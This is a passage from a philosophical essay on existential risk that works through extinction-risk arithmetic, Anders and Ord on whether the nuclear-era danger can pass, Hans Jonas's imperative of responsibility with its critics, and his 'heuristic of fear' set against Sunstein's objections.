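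Anders called the catastrophe "even probable", but he did not quite say that it must happen sooner or later. That conclusion does not follow from his premises, as simple arithmetic shows.

Suppose that each year brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction. The chance of surviving a century is then 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. With a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, it is about 90 per cent. Any constant risk, however small, makes extinction certain in the very long run. But if the risk starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every decade, extinction is not certain, even in the very long run.

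| Yearly risk of extinction | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% throughout | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 0.1% throughout | 90% | 37% | 0 |
| 1% at first, halving every decade | 82% | 82% | 82% |

If the risk of extinction halves every decade, it never reaches zero, so extinction remains possible every year, as Anders said. Yet humanity has about a four in five chance of never going extinct, because the yearly risks add up to 10 percentage points in the first decade, 5 in the second, 2.5 in the third and so on, and the total never passes 20. As long as no single year makes extinction certain, humanity has some chance of lasting forever if and only if the yearly risks add up to a finite total.

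Extinction can be certain in the long run even if the yearly risk keeps falling. If the risk were 1 per cent in the first year, 1/2 per cent in the second, 1/3 per cent in the third and so on, the sum of the yearly risks would grow without limit, and extinction would eventually be certain. The chance of lasting a million years would still be about 87 per cent.

Similar calculations apply to Anders's warning about "not yet" and "never". He imagined people saying that the world had passed the test by surviving the first and most dangerous years with the bomb. Eighty-one years have passed since Hiroshima. If the yearly risk had been 10 per cent, humanity would have had about one chance in 5,000 of surviving this long, so its survival is strong evidence against a risk that high. If the risk had been 1 per cent, the chance would have been 44 per cent, so survival is only weak evidence against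 it. Some philosophers doubt that survival is evidence at all, because nobody would be around to observe the opposite result. Anders was therefore right that the record should not reassure anyone very much.

### Can the danger pass?

Ord agrees with Anders about when the danger began, and dates it to the first atomic test in July 1945. But he sees the present as a dangerous period that humanity can get through. He estimates the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six. If every century were that dangerous, the chance of lasting a thousand years would be about 16 per cent, so he concludes that the period has to be short, whether it ends in catastrophe or in safety. He hopes it will lead to "existential security", in which the risk is low and stays low.

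Anyone who believes in this has to assume that people can build safeguards that last longer than any institution has so far, and that new inventions will not create dangers as fast as people remove the old ones. Anders gives some reason for doubt, since in his account only a resolution, renewed daily, keeps people from using the bomb. If resolutions always have some chance of lapsing, people may be unable to reduce the risk below some minimum. How much this matters depends on how high the minimum is. At one in a million per year, humanity would still have a 37 per cent chance of lasting another million years.

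Anders's picture of a daily refusal also suits the nuclear threat better than climate change. According to the essay in The Brooklyn Rail, replacing "atom" with "climate" in his writing changes the task, because protecting the future from the bomb means preventing an act, while protecting it from global warming means taking action.

Anders has to say what makes an age the time of the end. If the bare possibility of self-destruction is enough, Ord can accept the whole argument. A world with a yearly risk of one in a billion would still count as the time of the end, but its inhabitants would have little more reason to fear self-destruction than people before 1945 had to fear asteroids. If Anders means that the danger will always be serious, he needs to show that no political change could ever make it small, and the permanence of the blueprints does not show that. Ord's position is stronger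 here, though his own hope remains unproven. The disagreement affects what people should do, because Anders gives every generation the same task, while Ord's view implies that people living through the dangerous period can do far more good than those who come later.

In *Apocalypse-Blindness and Insight*, Brewer (2026) interprets Anders's claim that the atomic age is the end of history to mean that the bomb was so new that it ended historical novelty itself. Philosophers in Kant's tradition usually distinguish particular events from the basic conditions that make experience possible, and assume that events cannot alter those conditions. Anders discovered that they can, since the invention of the bomb changed how human life is related to history and time. But Brewer argues that Anders also disavows this discovery, and that the contradiction limits both his philosophical insight and his political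 project.

If one event in 1945 could change the basic conditions of history, Anders needs to explain why no later event could change them again. He argues that people cannot suddenly lose the ability to do what they can do now. That may be true of building bombs, but an age also depends on who is in a position to use them and whether anyone still wants to.

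## Jonas's imperative and the duty that humanity continue

Anders gave several reasons for preventing the end of humanity, but he did not try to prove that there ought to be human beings at all. Jonas thought such a proof was needed. Most philosophers had left the question alone, as they could while nobody was able to end the human race. *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), which Jonas first gave as a talk in Los Angeles, explains what earlier moralists had taken for granted and why nobody could do so any longer.

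### What the older ethics assumed

Jonas held that all earlier ethics rested on three unspoken assumptions: that the human condition was fixed, that anyone could work out from it fairly easily what was good for human beings, and that people's actions, and therefore their responsibility, did not reach far.

Jonas first cites the chorus in Sophocles' *Antigone*, which praises man for ploughing the earth, netting the fish and taming the horse. He hears some anxiety in the praise, because man is still small beside an earth that never tires and a sea that never runs out of fish. People could do good or evil to one another inside the city, but nothing they did affected nature as a whole. Moral rules therefore dealt with neighbours, who shared what Jonas calls "a common present", and nobody blamed a man for the remote effects of a well-meant act. A decent person needed no science to follow these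 rules, and Kant thought that ordinary intelligence could find the right answer as well as any philosopher.

Modern technology has greatly extended the reach of human action. The effects spread across the planet, accumulate and often cannot be undone. One car does no measurable harm, but a billion cars help change the climate for centuries. Later generations then have to act in conditions their ancestors never met, so past experience is of little use to them. Jonas concluded that people now have a duty to find out what their actions will do and, because they can do more than they can foresee, to recognise how little they know. Anders had described a gap between what people can make and what they can imagine, whereas Jonas was concerned with the gap between what they can make and what they can predict. Better science could narrow Jonas's gap, though he doubted that it could close it.

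The human condition is no longer fixed either. Jonas discussed three prospects from the medicine of his time: slowing ageing, controlling behaviour with drugs or electrodes, and redesigning people's genes. These prospects also make the human good harder to know. While everyone died by eighty or so, nobody had to decide how long a human life should be. If people stopped dying, he pointed out, they would also have to stop having children, and there would be no new people to see the world for the first time. He admitted to a bias on this question and wanted only to show that the old rules could not settle it.

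Jonas was too sweeping when he spoke of "all previous ethics". Edmund Burke described society as a partnership between the dead, the living and the unborn, as Moreta Reyes (2025) recalls in *La última frontera de la filosofía*. Kant thought it a crime against human nature for one generation to keep later ones from deciding things for themselves. Chernilo (2017), in *Responsibility*, contrasts this passage with Jonas's picture of Kant. In the nineteenth century, the English philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that, for a utilitarian, a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime conceivable, but he said this only in passing, about something nobody expected. Jonas was right that no government had ever needed to make the survival of the species an aim of policy.

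### Four versions of one command

Jonas stated his new principle in four ways, in the talk and again on a single page of *The Imperative of Responsibility*:

- Act so that what you do has effects "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life".
- Act so that the effects are not "destructive of the future possibility of such life".
- "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth."
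- When you choose now, "include the future wholeness of Man among the objects of your will".

The four versions are not quite equivalent. The one about continuation on earth leaves out the word "genuine", so a government could obey it while turning future generations into contented slaves. The one about wholeness is the only version that requires people to want something, rather than just to avoid certain actions. Jonas's later arguments mostly depend on the version about genuine human life.

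All four formulations of Jonas's imperative set limits and do not specify how many people there should be or how happy they should be. They also leave out probability, although almost any large policy has some tiny chance of contributing to a disaster. Jonas dealt with that problem separately, by forbidding anyone to stake humanity in a gamble.

Jonas addressed his principle to governments more than to private persons, which is one way it differs from Kant's. Kant's rule, which Anders adapted for objects, tests a single person's plans. Someone tempted to make a false promise should imagine everybody making them. Nobody would then believe promises, so the plan would defeat itself.

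A plan to let humanity die out is not self-defeating, since everyone could follow it and it would succeed. A generation could also live well at the expense of later ones, or ruin itself for their sake, without contradicting itself. Jonas says the only difference is that the series of generations stops in the first case and goes on in the second. He concludes that the duty to keep it going must come from somewhere other than logical consistency.

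A follower of Kant could reply that Kant also tested whether a rational being could want the world in question. Kant thought that people could consistently imagine a world where everyone neglected their talents, but that no rational being could want it. The Kantian might say the same of a world without rational beings, but a person who wants such a world may be gloomy without being irrational. The Kantian would have to add that rational beings are worth having, which is what Jonas was trying to establish.

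The two principles also treat "everyone" differently. In Kant's test, a person imagines what would happen if everyone acted as he does, though he knows they won't. Jonas was concerned with what millions of people actually do together and how it affects the future. Still, Chernilo thinks Jonas stayed closer to Kant than he liked to admit, since he copied the form of Kant's command and wanted above all to leave later generations able to govern themselves.

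### What "genuine" means

Jonas wanted to protect the essence of humanity as well as its existence. He wrote that there should always be a world fit for people, inhabited by a mankind "worthy of the human name". A few survivors barely living on a ruined planet might not meet this standard, and neither might healthy, comfortable people whose nature someone had altered.

Most of Jonas's early examples are of comfortable people. Schools might give children drugs to make them learn, doctors might calm aggressive patients with electrodes in the brain, and firms might use similar methods to get more work out of their employees. People might even have their brains' pleasure centres stimulated without having anything to be pleased about. Jonas did not object to relieving the symptoms of the mentally ill. But he thought that each time people used a mechanism instead of dealing with a human problem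 in a human way, they moved a step from being responsible subjects towards being "programmed behavior systems", with or without consent.

It is hard to say what Jonas means by the essence of man. Theis (2019), in *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung*, collects Jonas's phrases for it, such as "the idea of Man" and "the true man", and finds that readers can guess only roughly what they mean. He wonders whether the phrases draw on the biblical belief that God made man in his own image. But Chernilo quotes a passage in which Jonas refuses to prescribe any particular image of man and asks only that people keep the range of human possibilities open.

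These statements fit together best if "genuine" means capable of responsibility. The article *Responsibility to Others in the Future* (2021) reads Jonas as requiring that future people be free enough to look beyond their own interests. On this reading, a poor, quarrelsome and miserable population would meet the requirement, but one that its rulers kept docile with drugs would not, however happy it was.

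The same reading makes sense of Jonas's claim in the 1972 talk that humanity ought to go on even if unhappiness always outweighs happiness, and even if immorality outweighs morality. Only someone who could have done right can do wrong, so a wicked humanity would still have the capacity he cared about.

This reading does not support all of Jonas's worries. People who lived for three hundred years could be as responsible as anyone, so his doubts about long life would need another basis. Responsibility also comes in degrees. A child who takes a pill to concentrate in class has not become a machine, and Jonas gives no way to tell how many such steps people could take before their lives stopped being genuine.

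### The newborn child

People usually have duties to one another because each can make claims on the other. Future people cannot vote, sue or return a favour. "The non-existent has no lobby," Jonas observed, and by the time they can complain, the people who harmed them will be dead. He therefore looked for a kind of responsibility that does not depend on exchange, and found it in parents' responsibility for their children.

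Parents look after a baby without any agreement with it or expectation of repayment, and most feel the duty before anyone explains it. Jonas wrote that the newborn's "mere breathing" addresses an "ought" to everyone around it, namely to take care of it. "Look and you know," he added. He offered this as the one plain case in which a fact and a duty coincide, and thought it was enough to refute the philosophers who kept the two apart.

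According to *Responsibility to Others in the Future*, such a duty arises when a living thing is vulnerable and within somebody's power, whether or not it is useful or able to talk. Parental responsibility is special, according to Theis, because it covers the whole child, continues without a break, and prepares the child to be responsible for itself one day. Jonas's other model is the statesman, who, unlike a parent, sought the job and cares mostly for strangers. He must also do nothing that would prevent people like him from appearing again.

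Burckhart (2012), in *Ethik der Verantwortung*, objects that Jonas's model rests on unequal pairs, parents and children or rulers and citizens, and therefore misses the responsibility people share as equals. This objection is serious in the political case, because citizens do not depend on rulers as babies depend on parents. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* argues that Jonas's theory would lose its universal validity if even one person felt nothing in front of a newborn. That test is too strict, because someone who feels nothing for a starving baby is more likely to lack a moral capacity than to have refuted the theory.

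The model is weak because a newborn already exists. Theis reports that Jonas himself thought a child has no right to exist before it exists. The example therefore shows that people must look after whoever is born, and perhaps leave them a habitable planet, but not that anyone must be born. Jonas saw this difficulty and said that the duty is strictly to "the idea of Man" rather than to future individuals.

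On Jonas's view, people owe the duty that humanity continue to no one in particular, so he does not have to explain whom a harmful policy wrongs. This is a great advantage because, as Parfit noticed, large policies change who will exist by changing who meets whom and when they have children. Moreta Reyes gives the example of a choice between a dirty energy policy that causes a climate disaster in two hundred years and a clean one that does not. The people who suffer the disaster would never have been born under the clean policy, so they cannot say it would have been better for them, and it is hard to explain whom the dirty policy wrongs.

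But the baby's claim was vivid because a baby can go hungry. When Jonas moved from the child to the idea of Man, which cannot go hungry, he could no longer rely on his best evidence.

### From purpose to duty

In 1972 Jonas had no proof that humanity ought to continue. "And here is where I get stuck," he told his audience, "and where we all get stuck." Modern science had given people their new powers, and it had also destroyed the beliefs about nature on which they might have based rules for using them. His book contains the attempt he had not yet made. In outline, it goes as follows:

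1. Living things have purposes.
2. It is better that there should be purposes than that there should be none.
3. Whatever is good in itself ought to exist, and anyone who can recognise this and act on it has a duty to do so.
4. As far as anyone knows, only human beings can, so only they can be responsible.
5. Responsible beings must see to it that responsibility does not disappear from the world.
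6. So there ought to be human beings.

Jonas based the claim about purposes on metabolism. A stone lasts without doing anything, but an organism must constantly replace the matter it is made of or it dies. Because an organism's existence depends on its own activity, Jonas concluded that even the simplest one is concerned with staying alive.

A biologist could describe a bacterium that swims towards sugar without supposing that anything matters to the bacterium, since natural selection favoured the ones that swam that way. Jonas answered that striving creatures could not have come from wholly unstriving matter, so matter must already have contained something like striving. That is a poor argument, because a whole can have properties that its parts lack, just as water is wet although no single molecule of it is. Theis also points out that Jonas wavers over whether purposes begin with life or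 lie hidden in all matter, and thinks that it makes no sense to speak of purpose in mere matter.

Hiroshi Toya's *未来世代への責任と傷つきやすさ* ("Responsibility to Future Generations and Vulnerability", 2015) reconstructs a cleverer argument by Jonas, that anyone who denies that there are purposes has a purpose in denying it, and so contradicts himself. This proves that humans have purposes, but not that bacteria do. Jonas's argument about humanity needs only the human case. Whether bacteria have purposes matters more to his belief that people may also have duties to nature for its own sake.

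It is much harder to show that having purposes is good. A purpose makes some things good for it, as a sharp edge is good for cutting. Jonas needs the existence of purposes to be good in itself. He called this intuitively certain and adopted it as an axiom, though according to Theis he was not sure whether it was true simply by definition. In an endnote he conceded that the axiom was "somewhat of an argumentum ad hominem", since it exploits people's spontaneous preference for one of two possibilities, both of them logically open. (In this older sense, an argument *ad hominem* starts from what the listener already believes. It need not be an insult.)

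Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, treats the endnote as a clue to the whole book. He suggests that Jonas put forward his axioms from political urgency rather than philosophical certainty, and may have learned from Spinoza how to suit an argument to its audience, though Dinneen says the connection with Spinoza is difficult to see. A simpler explanation seems to be that Jonas had run out of arguments and was honest enough to say so. On either reading, a person who lacks the preference has made no logical mistake.

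Jonas argued against pessimists such as Arthur Schopenhauer, who thought that striving mostly leads to suffering. He held that only something that exists can have value, so existence is better than nothingness even when it contains a great deal of evil, because it at least leaves room for good. But if nothingness can have no value, good or bad, it is hard to see how it can be worse than existence. Jonas also thought it paradoxical to make the denial of all purpose one's purpose. Yet a liquidator does something similar when working to bring a company's activity to an end.

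Critics most often accuse Jonas of inferring what ought to be from what is, a step he himself called risky. The rule against this inference goes back to David Hume, and Jonas called it a dogma. Dinneen explains that Jonas thought the rule depended on a view of nature as free of value, which philosophers had taken from the natural sciences without asking whether any other view was possible. Jonas was right that other views are possible, but Hume's rule holds even if nature has value, because a conclusion about what people ought to do needs at least one premise about what is good or right.

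Jonas does not break the rule against deriving prescriptions from descriptions, because he says near the start that purposes are good. Bertrand Guillaume (2019) makes this point in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, where he says that Jonas's reasoning is prescriptive from beginning to end and therefore risks being circular.

This charge is fair to one part of the argument. Jonas defines the good as something whose mere possibility includes a demand that it become real, so anyone who agrees that a thing is good in this sense has already agreed that it ought to exist. People normally use the word more loosely. A second Bach would be good, but nobody does wrong by failing to produce one. The argument as a whole is not circular, since a person could accept that life is good and still doubt that there must always be human beings. Jonas also relies on a rational metaphysics,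 a theory of what exists that reason alone could justify. Guillaume sees this as a deeper weakness because, in his view, Jonas never shows that such a theory is possible.

The last step of Jonas's argument, from responsibility to the survival of humanity, deserves more criticism than it gets. People must keep their promises, but they have no duty to make sure that there are always promises to keep. Why should responsibility be different? One answer is that vulnerable creatures need someone to look after them. But humans are also the chief danger to other species, most of which would do better without humans, even if they lost a guardian. Jonas can reply that responsibility is worth having for its own sake, because without it there would be no right or wrong anywhere in the known world. He wrote of "the foothold for a moral universe in the physical world". The claim that responsibility is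 valuable in itself is a new axiom. It is more attractive than the one about purposes, and a reader can accept it without any of the biology.

### Apel's sceptic

The German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who replied to Jonas in *The problem of a macroethic of responsibility to the future* (1987), wanted to justify a similar duty without metaphysics. According to Toya, Apel objected that Jonas had simply decided on his theory of being and had no argument to offer a sceptic who did not share it.

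Apel's own view, discourse ethics, starts from what people commit themselves to when they argue. Anyone who claims that something is true implies that he could defend it in a free discussion among equals, open to everybody. No real discussion meets this standard, but anyone who argues seriously takes on a duty to help bring real discussions closer to it. Nobody could do this if the participants died out, so the duty includes keeping humanity alive. A sceptic who argues against the duty relies on it when he argues, so his opinion conflicts with his act of stating it.

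This argument does not refute the sceptic. Two people playing chess must keep to the rules until the game is over, but they do not thereby promise that there will always be chess. Similarly, a sceptic who argues for human extinction needs listeners only while he is arguing.

Jonas seems to have answered discourse ethics only once, in an interview that Toya cites. He said that it could deal only with rational beings who exist at the same time as oneself. Toya, who sides with Jonas, adds that it leaves out babies and others who cannot take part in discussions. Apel replied that babies will be able to later. Toya objects that nobody can know this of a particular baby, or know which future beings will become partners in discussion. He also thinks that a sense of what is good moves people to act in a way that the wish to avoid contradicting oneself never could.

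Neither Jonas nor Apel can force a determined sceptic to care whether humanity survives. That may be too much to ask. Nobody can prove to such a sceptic that torture is wrong either, yet people are no less sure that it is. Jonas eventually called his own theory one option among others. It works best as an account of what someone who already wants humanity to continue might value.

### The value of future lives

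Writers on existential risk usually give a different account. Many appeal, as Parfit did, to the good lives that extinction would prevent. Bostrom calculated in 2013 that if a billion people lived on Earth at any one time for another billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be ten thousand trillion lives. Others appeal to the lost potential in Bostrom's definition of existential risk.

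Moreta Reyes combines these ideas with Jonas's. In his view, Jonas supplies the reason why humanity must continue, and Parfit supplies the method for thinking about it, which is to judge outcomes by how much good they contain rather than whom they benefit. But the two are not so easy to combine, because Jonas said that the duty holds regardless of how happiness and unhappiness are distributed. Someone who adds up the good and bad in future lives cannot say the duty holds regardless, since the sum might be negative.

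Not everyone in the field relies on such sums. Ord also argues that human beings may be the only creatures in the universe who can act on moral reasons, and that this gives their survival a special importance, which is close to Jonas's own view. In most real cases the different reasons lead to the same policy, and they diverge only in more unusual ones, since nobody on either side wants a nuclear war or an engineered plague.

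### No children, new beings, fewer people

Suppose everyone alive calmly and freely decides to have no children. Machines look after the last old people, and nobody suffers. If an act is wrong only when it wrongs someone who exists at some time, it is hard to find anything wrong with this decision.

Jonas would forbid humanity to end its own existence. In a passage that Chernilo quotes, he allows that an individual may sometimes have a right to commit suicide, but says that "under no circumstances has mankind that right". He argues that nobody can obtain future humanity's consent to its own non-existence. This is an odd reason, because nobody can obtain its consent to existence either. He places the duty to continue on mankind as a whole rather than on each person, so any couple may remain childless as long as enough others have children.

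However, if every couple makes the same permissible choice, it is hard to say who has done wrong. The best answer is probably the government, since Jonas addressed his principle to public policy. A government could make it easier to raise children long before it considered forcing anyone to have them.

Parfit's reasoning also implies that the decision to have no children would be wrong, provided that the missing lives would have been good. It would be wrong by the argument from lost potential too, if the potential was for something worth having. If the next thousand years were likely to bring far more misery than happiness, someone who counted only welfare would have to approve of the decision, but Jonas would not. He asked for a world fit to live in, which presumably rules out the very worst futures, but he never said how bad a future must be to count as unfit.

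If humanity gave way peacefully to artificial beings wiser and kinder than people, Bostrom would not have to count the change as a catastrophe, because his definition of existential risk refers to intelligent life that originates on Earth. He has also defended the deliberate enhancement of human beings. Someone who counts the value of lives would ask whether the successors were conscious and whether their lives went well. Moreta Reyes says that anyone who wants to protect the long-term future must decide whether to preserve *Homo sapiens* or to spread consciousness in any form.

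Jonas's principle refers to "human" life, so it seems to forbid replacing people with machine successors. It is less clear whether his argument for the principle forbids this too. If the point is to keep responsibility in the world, and the successors are more responsible than people ever were, he has no obvious reason to object. He would probably have denied that they could be responsible at all. In his philosophy, only a being that has to keep itself alive has any concerns of its own, and a machine without a metabolism is not trying to stay alive. This reply depends on his theory of the organism, and an engineer might answer it by building a machine that has to feed itself to survive.

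Jonas made a better objection when he argued against plans to redesign human genes. He asked who would choose the new image of man, by what standards and with what knowledge. Nobody today can tell for certain whether an artificial being has an inner life. If people gave way to successors without one, nobody would be left to notice the mistake. Someone who cares only about the value of future lives has as much reason to fear this as Jonas did.

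The two ethics differ most in how they treat the number of lives. In one possible future, a hundred million people live well on Earth for a million years. In another, a hundred billion people, spread over many planets, live almost as well for the same period. If everyone lives for a century, the first future contains a trillion lives and the second a thousand trillion. Someone who adds up welfare must think the second nearly a thousand times better.

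Moreta Reyes credits Parfit with the view that more total welfare is always better, but Parfit was uneasy about this view. He pointed out that it implies an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy people. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion and spent years looking for a way to avoid it.

Jonas has no such problem, because both futures satisfy his principle. He might prefer the large one for safety, since a disaster on one planet could not kill everybody, but he would see no duty to fill the galaxy. On his view, humanity would have done its duty even if it could have had the large future and settled permanently for the small one. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, and on his view humanity might then have lost most of what mattered.

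This difference affects how much people alive today have to give up. If a thousand trillion lives are at stake, almost any sacrifice by eight billion people looks worthwhile. Jonas asks for less, since people have met his demand once they have made genuine human life secure. But he does not say how much they may have to sacrifice to do that. Chernilo raises the case of people who are too poor to lead a fully human life and could escape poverty only by using up resources that later generations will need. Jonas's principle forbids a government to ruin the future to help them, but he gives no rule for deciding how long they must stay poor to protect later generations.

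## Fear as a way of finding out what is at stake

Jonas wanted to protect genuine human life, but he never fully explained what makes a life genuine. In the second chapter of *The Imperative of Responsibility* he proposed a way of finding out, which he called the heuristic of fear. He wrote that we know what is at stake "only when we know that it is at stake". People should therefore imagine what technology might do to human beings, notice what makes them recoil, and work out from that what they want to keep.

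Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, connects Jonas's use of the word "heuristic" with the Greek *heuriskein*, to discover. The word usually means a rule of thumb, quick and sometimes wrong. Jonas did think fear acts faster than knowledge, but he cared more about what it reveals. He held that evil is much easier to perceive than good, because people notice it without looking for it and disagree about it less. A woman who has never wondered what privacy is good for may know at once when she finds a stranger has been reading her letters.

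Jonas did not claim that fear is always right, since what people fear most may not be what most deserves fear. He called the heuristic "an extremely useful first word" in the search for what is good, but not the last. *The Heuristics of Fear* (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015) corrects the common misreading that Jonas based the duty to preserve humanity on fear. He based it on his theory of being, and fear only helps people see what the duty protects and care about it.

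The heuristic is also separate from Jonas's rule that bad forecasts should count for more than good ones. A gambler who has staked his house may discover, as the roulette wheel slows, how much he loves the house. Learning what he values doesn't settle whether he should have made the bet, and Jonas needed a separate argument for that.

### Two duties

The victims of a slow disaster may not be born yet, and nobody can remember anything like it. Jonas therefore made it a first duty to form an idea of the distant effects of what people do now. This takes imagination as well as reason, and he hoped for a "comparative futurology" that would set out what different technologies might lead to. Dinneen explains that Jonas thought philosophers should listen to biologists, chemists and meteorologists about ecological limits, even though these scientists' numerical predictions were still uncertain.

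The second duty is to let oneself be moved by what one has imagined. Jonas thought that a theory of ethics must both justify a duty and explain why anyone would act on it, and that only feeling could connect the two. But misery in the year 2300 does not stir anyone's feelings by itself. People have to make themselves receptive to it through what he called a new kind of *éducation sentimentale*.

Jonas contrasted this with the fear of violent death, which the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought drove people to accept a government. People don't have to cultivate that fear, because it overcomes them when they face the danger. Jonas called it "pathological" in Kant's sense, meaning that it happens to a person, not that it is a sickness. The "spiritual" fear Jonas called for is deliberate, and people feel it for others whose fate they will never share.

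People cannot become afraid just by deciding to, which raises the question of whether anyone can have a duty to feel fear. Ferguson answers that they can at least direct their imagination. For example, a driver who once narrowly avoided a crash can deliberately recall it whenever he comes to the same junction. Aristotle had advised lawgivers to make distant dangers seem close so that citizens would stay on guard, and Jonas asked citizens to do this for themselves. On Ferguson's reading, someone who honestly tries and feels nothing has not neglected the duty. This makes the demand reasonable, but Jonas's own wording is stronger, since he speaks of summoning up the feeling.

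Anders had asked for something similar in the "Theses for the Atomic Age", where he told readers to "frighten thy neighbor as thyself" and to have the courage to be afraid, even though others might call them cowards. He too wanted people to fear unselfishly, for the generations to come, and he wanted this fear to drive them into the streets rather than into shelters.

Anders already knew what the danger was and what it threatened. He wanted people's fear to grow until it matched the bomb, as part of bringing their imagination level with what they can make. Jonas also wanted to use fear to learn what is at stake. It is obvious what is wrong with killing everyone, but less obvious what would be wrong with a drug that kept everyone contented.

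### Learning from invented cases

Lawyers and moral theologians have long practised casuistry, trying out known principles on particular cases. Jonas reversed the procedure by proposing to invent cases in order to discover principles that nobody had stated because nobody had needed them. The invented case only has to be possible. Jonas argued that doubt about whether the case will happen does not make any principle it reveals less certain.

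Jonas thought serious science fiction could show readers what is at stake, and gave Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) as an example. In the novel, the rulers breed people for their jobs and keep them happy with a drug. A reader may learn from it that she wants more from life than contentment, even if she doesn't believe anyone will ever build such a society.

Jonas had reasoned this way in his 1972 talk, when he said that people who stopped dying would also have to stop having children. Longer lives would have a milder effect of the same kind, because births must become rarer to keep the population the same size. In a constant population of eight billion where everyone dies at eighty, 100 million children are born each year and a quarter of the population is under twenty. If everyone died at eight hundred, those figures would fall to 10 million births a year and one person in forty.

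Jonas did not expect anyone to abolish death completely, but he imagined the result, and a world of old acquaintances made him uneasy. He worked back from that unease to something he thought valuable, the constant arrival of curious newcomers, which Arendt had called "natality". The old cannot recover that first curiosity, however much experience they accumulate. Nobody had any reason to list natality among the things that needed protecting while everybody still died.

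The unease may have another source, however. Jonas also suspected that people need a limit to their time to make their days count. One way to separate the two is to imagine that the immortals could settle other planets and keep having children there. Anyone whose unease then disappears was worried about the lack of newcomers, while anyone who still feels it may care about mortality itself. Jonas did not make this comparison, but his method needs such comparisons because people can be horrified by something without knowing which part of it horrifies them. Even careful use of the method would not show how many extra years of life a newcomer is worth, or that scientists should stop studying ageing.

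Imagining a horror may be most useful when its victims would not complain. A review of Jonas's book, Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, asks what would be wrong if our descendants did not mind having lost their dignity. Jonas replied that their silence would be "the gravest accusation". People made docile by drugs might be unable to miss their freedom, so only people who were still free could object.

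### Nuclear war and slow ruin

Jonas thought that plain fear could be the main safeguard against nuclear war, because the danger is sudden and easy to picture, and it threatens the people who would give the orders. He worried more about a gradual catastrophe, in which growing production, consumption and population would exhaust and pollute the planet until the damage continued by itself. People contribute to it without deciding to, just by living in an industrial society, and the early steps look harmless.

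In 1972 Jonas had called fear "so often the best substitute for genuine virtue or wisdom", but said that it fails where the danger is remote. He wondered whether only awe of the sacred could restrain people, and he did not think ethics could still rely on religion. In the book, he gives part of this task to cultivated fear. The task was large, because he believed that averting the slow catastrophe meant giving up the whole way of life of the advanced industrial societies, which he expected to be much harder than preventing nuclear war.

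Anders would have objected to the claim about nuclear war, because he spent much of his career explaining why people were not afraid of the bomb. The evidence is mixed. Kennedy and Khrushchev were badly frightened during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and drew back, as Jonas would have expected, but in quieter years most people hardly think about nuclear war, which fits Anders's view.

Jonas also used only half of Hobbes's account of fear. Hobbes thought fear makes people seek peace, but he also listed "diffidence", or mutual distrust, among the main causes of war, because people who expect an attack have a reason to strike first. A government that fears a surprise attack may keep its missiles ready to launch within minutes, which makes an accidental war more likely. Plain fear therefore protects less reliably against nuclear war than Jonas supposed.

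Jonas's argument was stronger for slow dangers. Governments agreed fairly quickly in 1987 to cut back the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but this is only an apparent exception. A thinner ozone layer threatened people already alive with skin cancer, so acting on it did not require cultivating fear for distant generations.

### Vivid dangers and likely ones

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the best-known case against relying on fear. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2003) criticizes the precautionary principle, a legal principle that calls for protective measures before anyone has proved harm. Several of his points also apply to attempts to learn from frightening pictures.

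People judge a danger to be likely if examples come easily to mind, so they worry about plane crashes and mostly ignore heat waves. Once an imagined danger has frightened them, they may also overlook how improbable it is. Sunstein cites a 2001 experiment in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The typical answer was $7 for a 1 per cent chance of the shock and $10 for a 99 per cent chance. When the threat was a loss of $20, the typical answers were $1 and $18. People took account of the odds when thinking about money, but hardly at all when thinking about pain. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, blame this neglect of probability for harmful overreactions in private life and politics.

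Fear is selective too. In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2005) argues that new technologies frighten people more than old dangers do because people mind losing what they have more than missing a gain, and many wrongly believe that nature is benign. He adds that different cultures fear different risks, often because people pick up their fears from those around them.

Germany's closure of its nuclear power stations shows the harm that relying on fear can do. The government decided to close them after the accident at Fukushima in 2011. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha later estimated that the closures led to about 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution, mainly because coal replaced much of the lost power. Most people can picture a reactor accident more easily than the lung damage caused by living near a coal plant.

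Jonas's defenders can reply that he used fear to discover values, not to measure risks. The people in the shock experiment were right that they did not want a shock. They misjudged how much a small chance of one should matter, which is a question the heuristic does not address. Coronel Tarancón (2023), in *La sabiduría del temor*, distinguishes paranoid fear from a rational, preventive kind that keeps to what scientists have found. *What is a Rational Response to Catastrophic Risk?* (2025), a project description from the South African research institute STIAS, defends Jonas's heuristic on the grounds that standard cost-benefit analysis handles catastrophic risks badly and that fear may be a necessary part of a rational response to them.

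This reply works for discovery but not for the second duty, where Jonas wanted fear to change what people do. People who act out of fear may well misjudge the odds. In a set of lecture slides, the Dutch philosopher Sabine Roeser (2019) sensibly proposes that science and statistics should inform emotions about risk, so that people do not neglect probability, and that emotions should in turn inform decisions, so that people do not overlook things like fairness and autonomy. Jonas accepted a role for statistics, since he asked people to listen to scientists first, but he did not explain how someone who has deliberately frightened himself should calm down enough to use the statistics.

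Selective fear calls for a different remedy, which is to use the heuristic in both directions. Anyone who imagines a disaster caused by a new medicine should also imagine a child dying of the disease it would have cured. Jonas seldom did this. According to Franzini Tibaldeo, he meant fear to counterbalance the hopes people already had for technology, and he accepted that in other periods hope and daring should take priority. Someone who disagrees with this judgement about the late twentieth century can still use the heuristic, but would spend more time imagining the harm that excessive caution might do.

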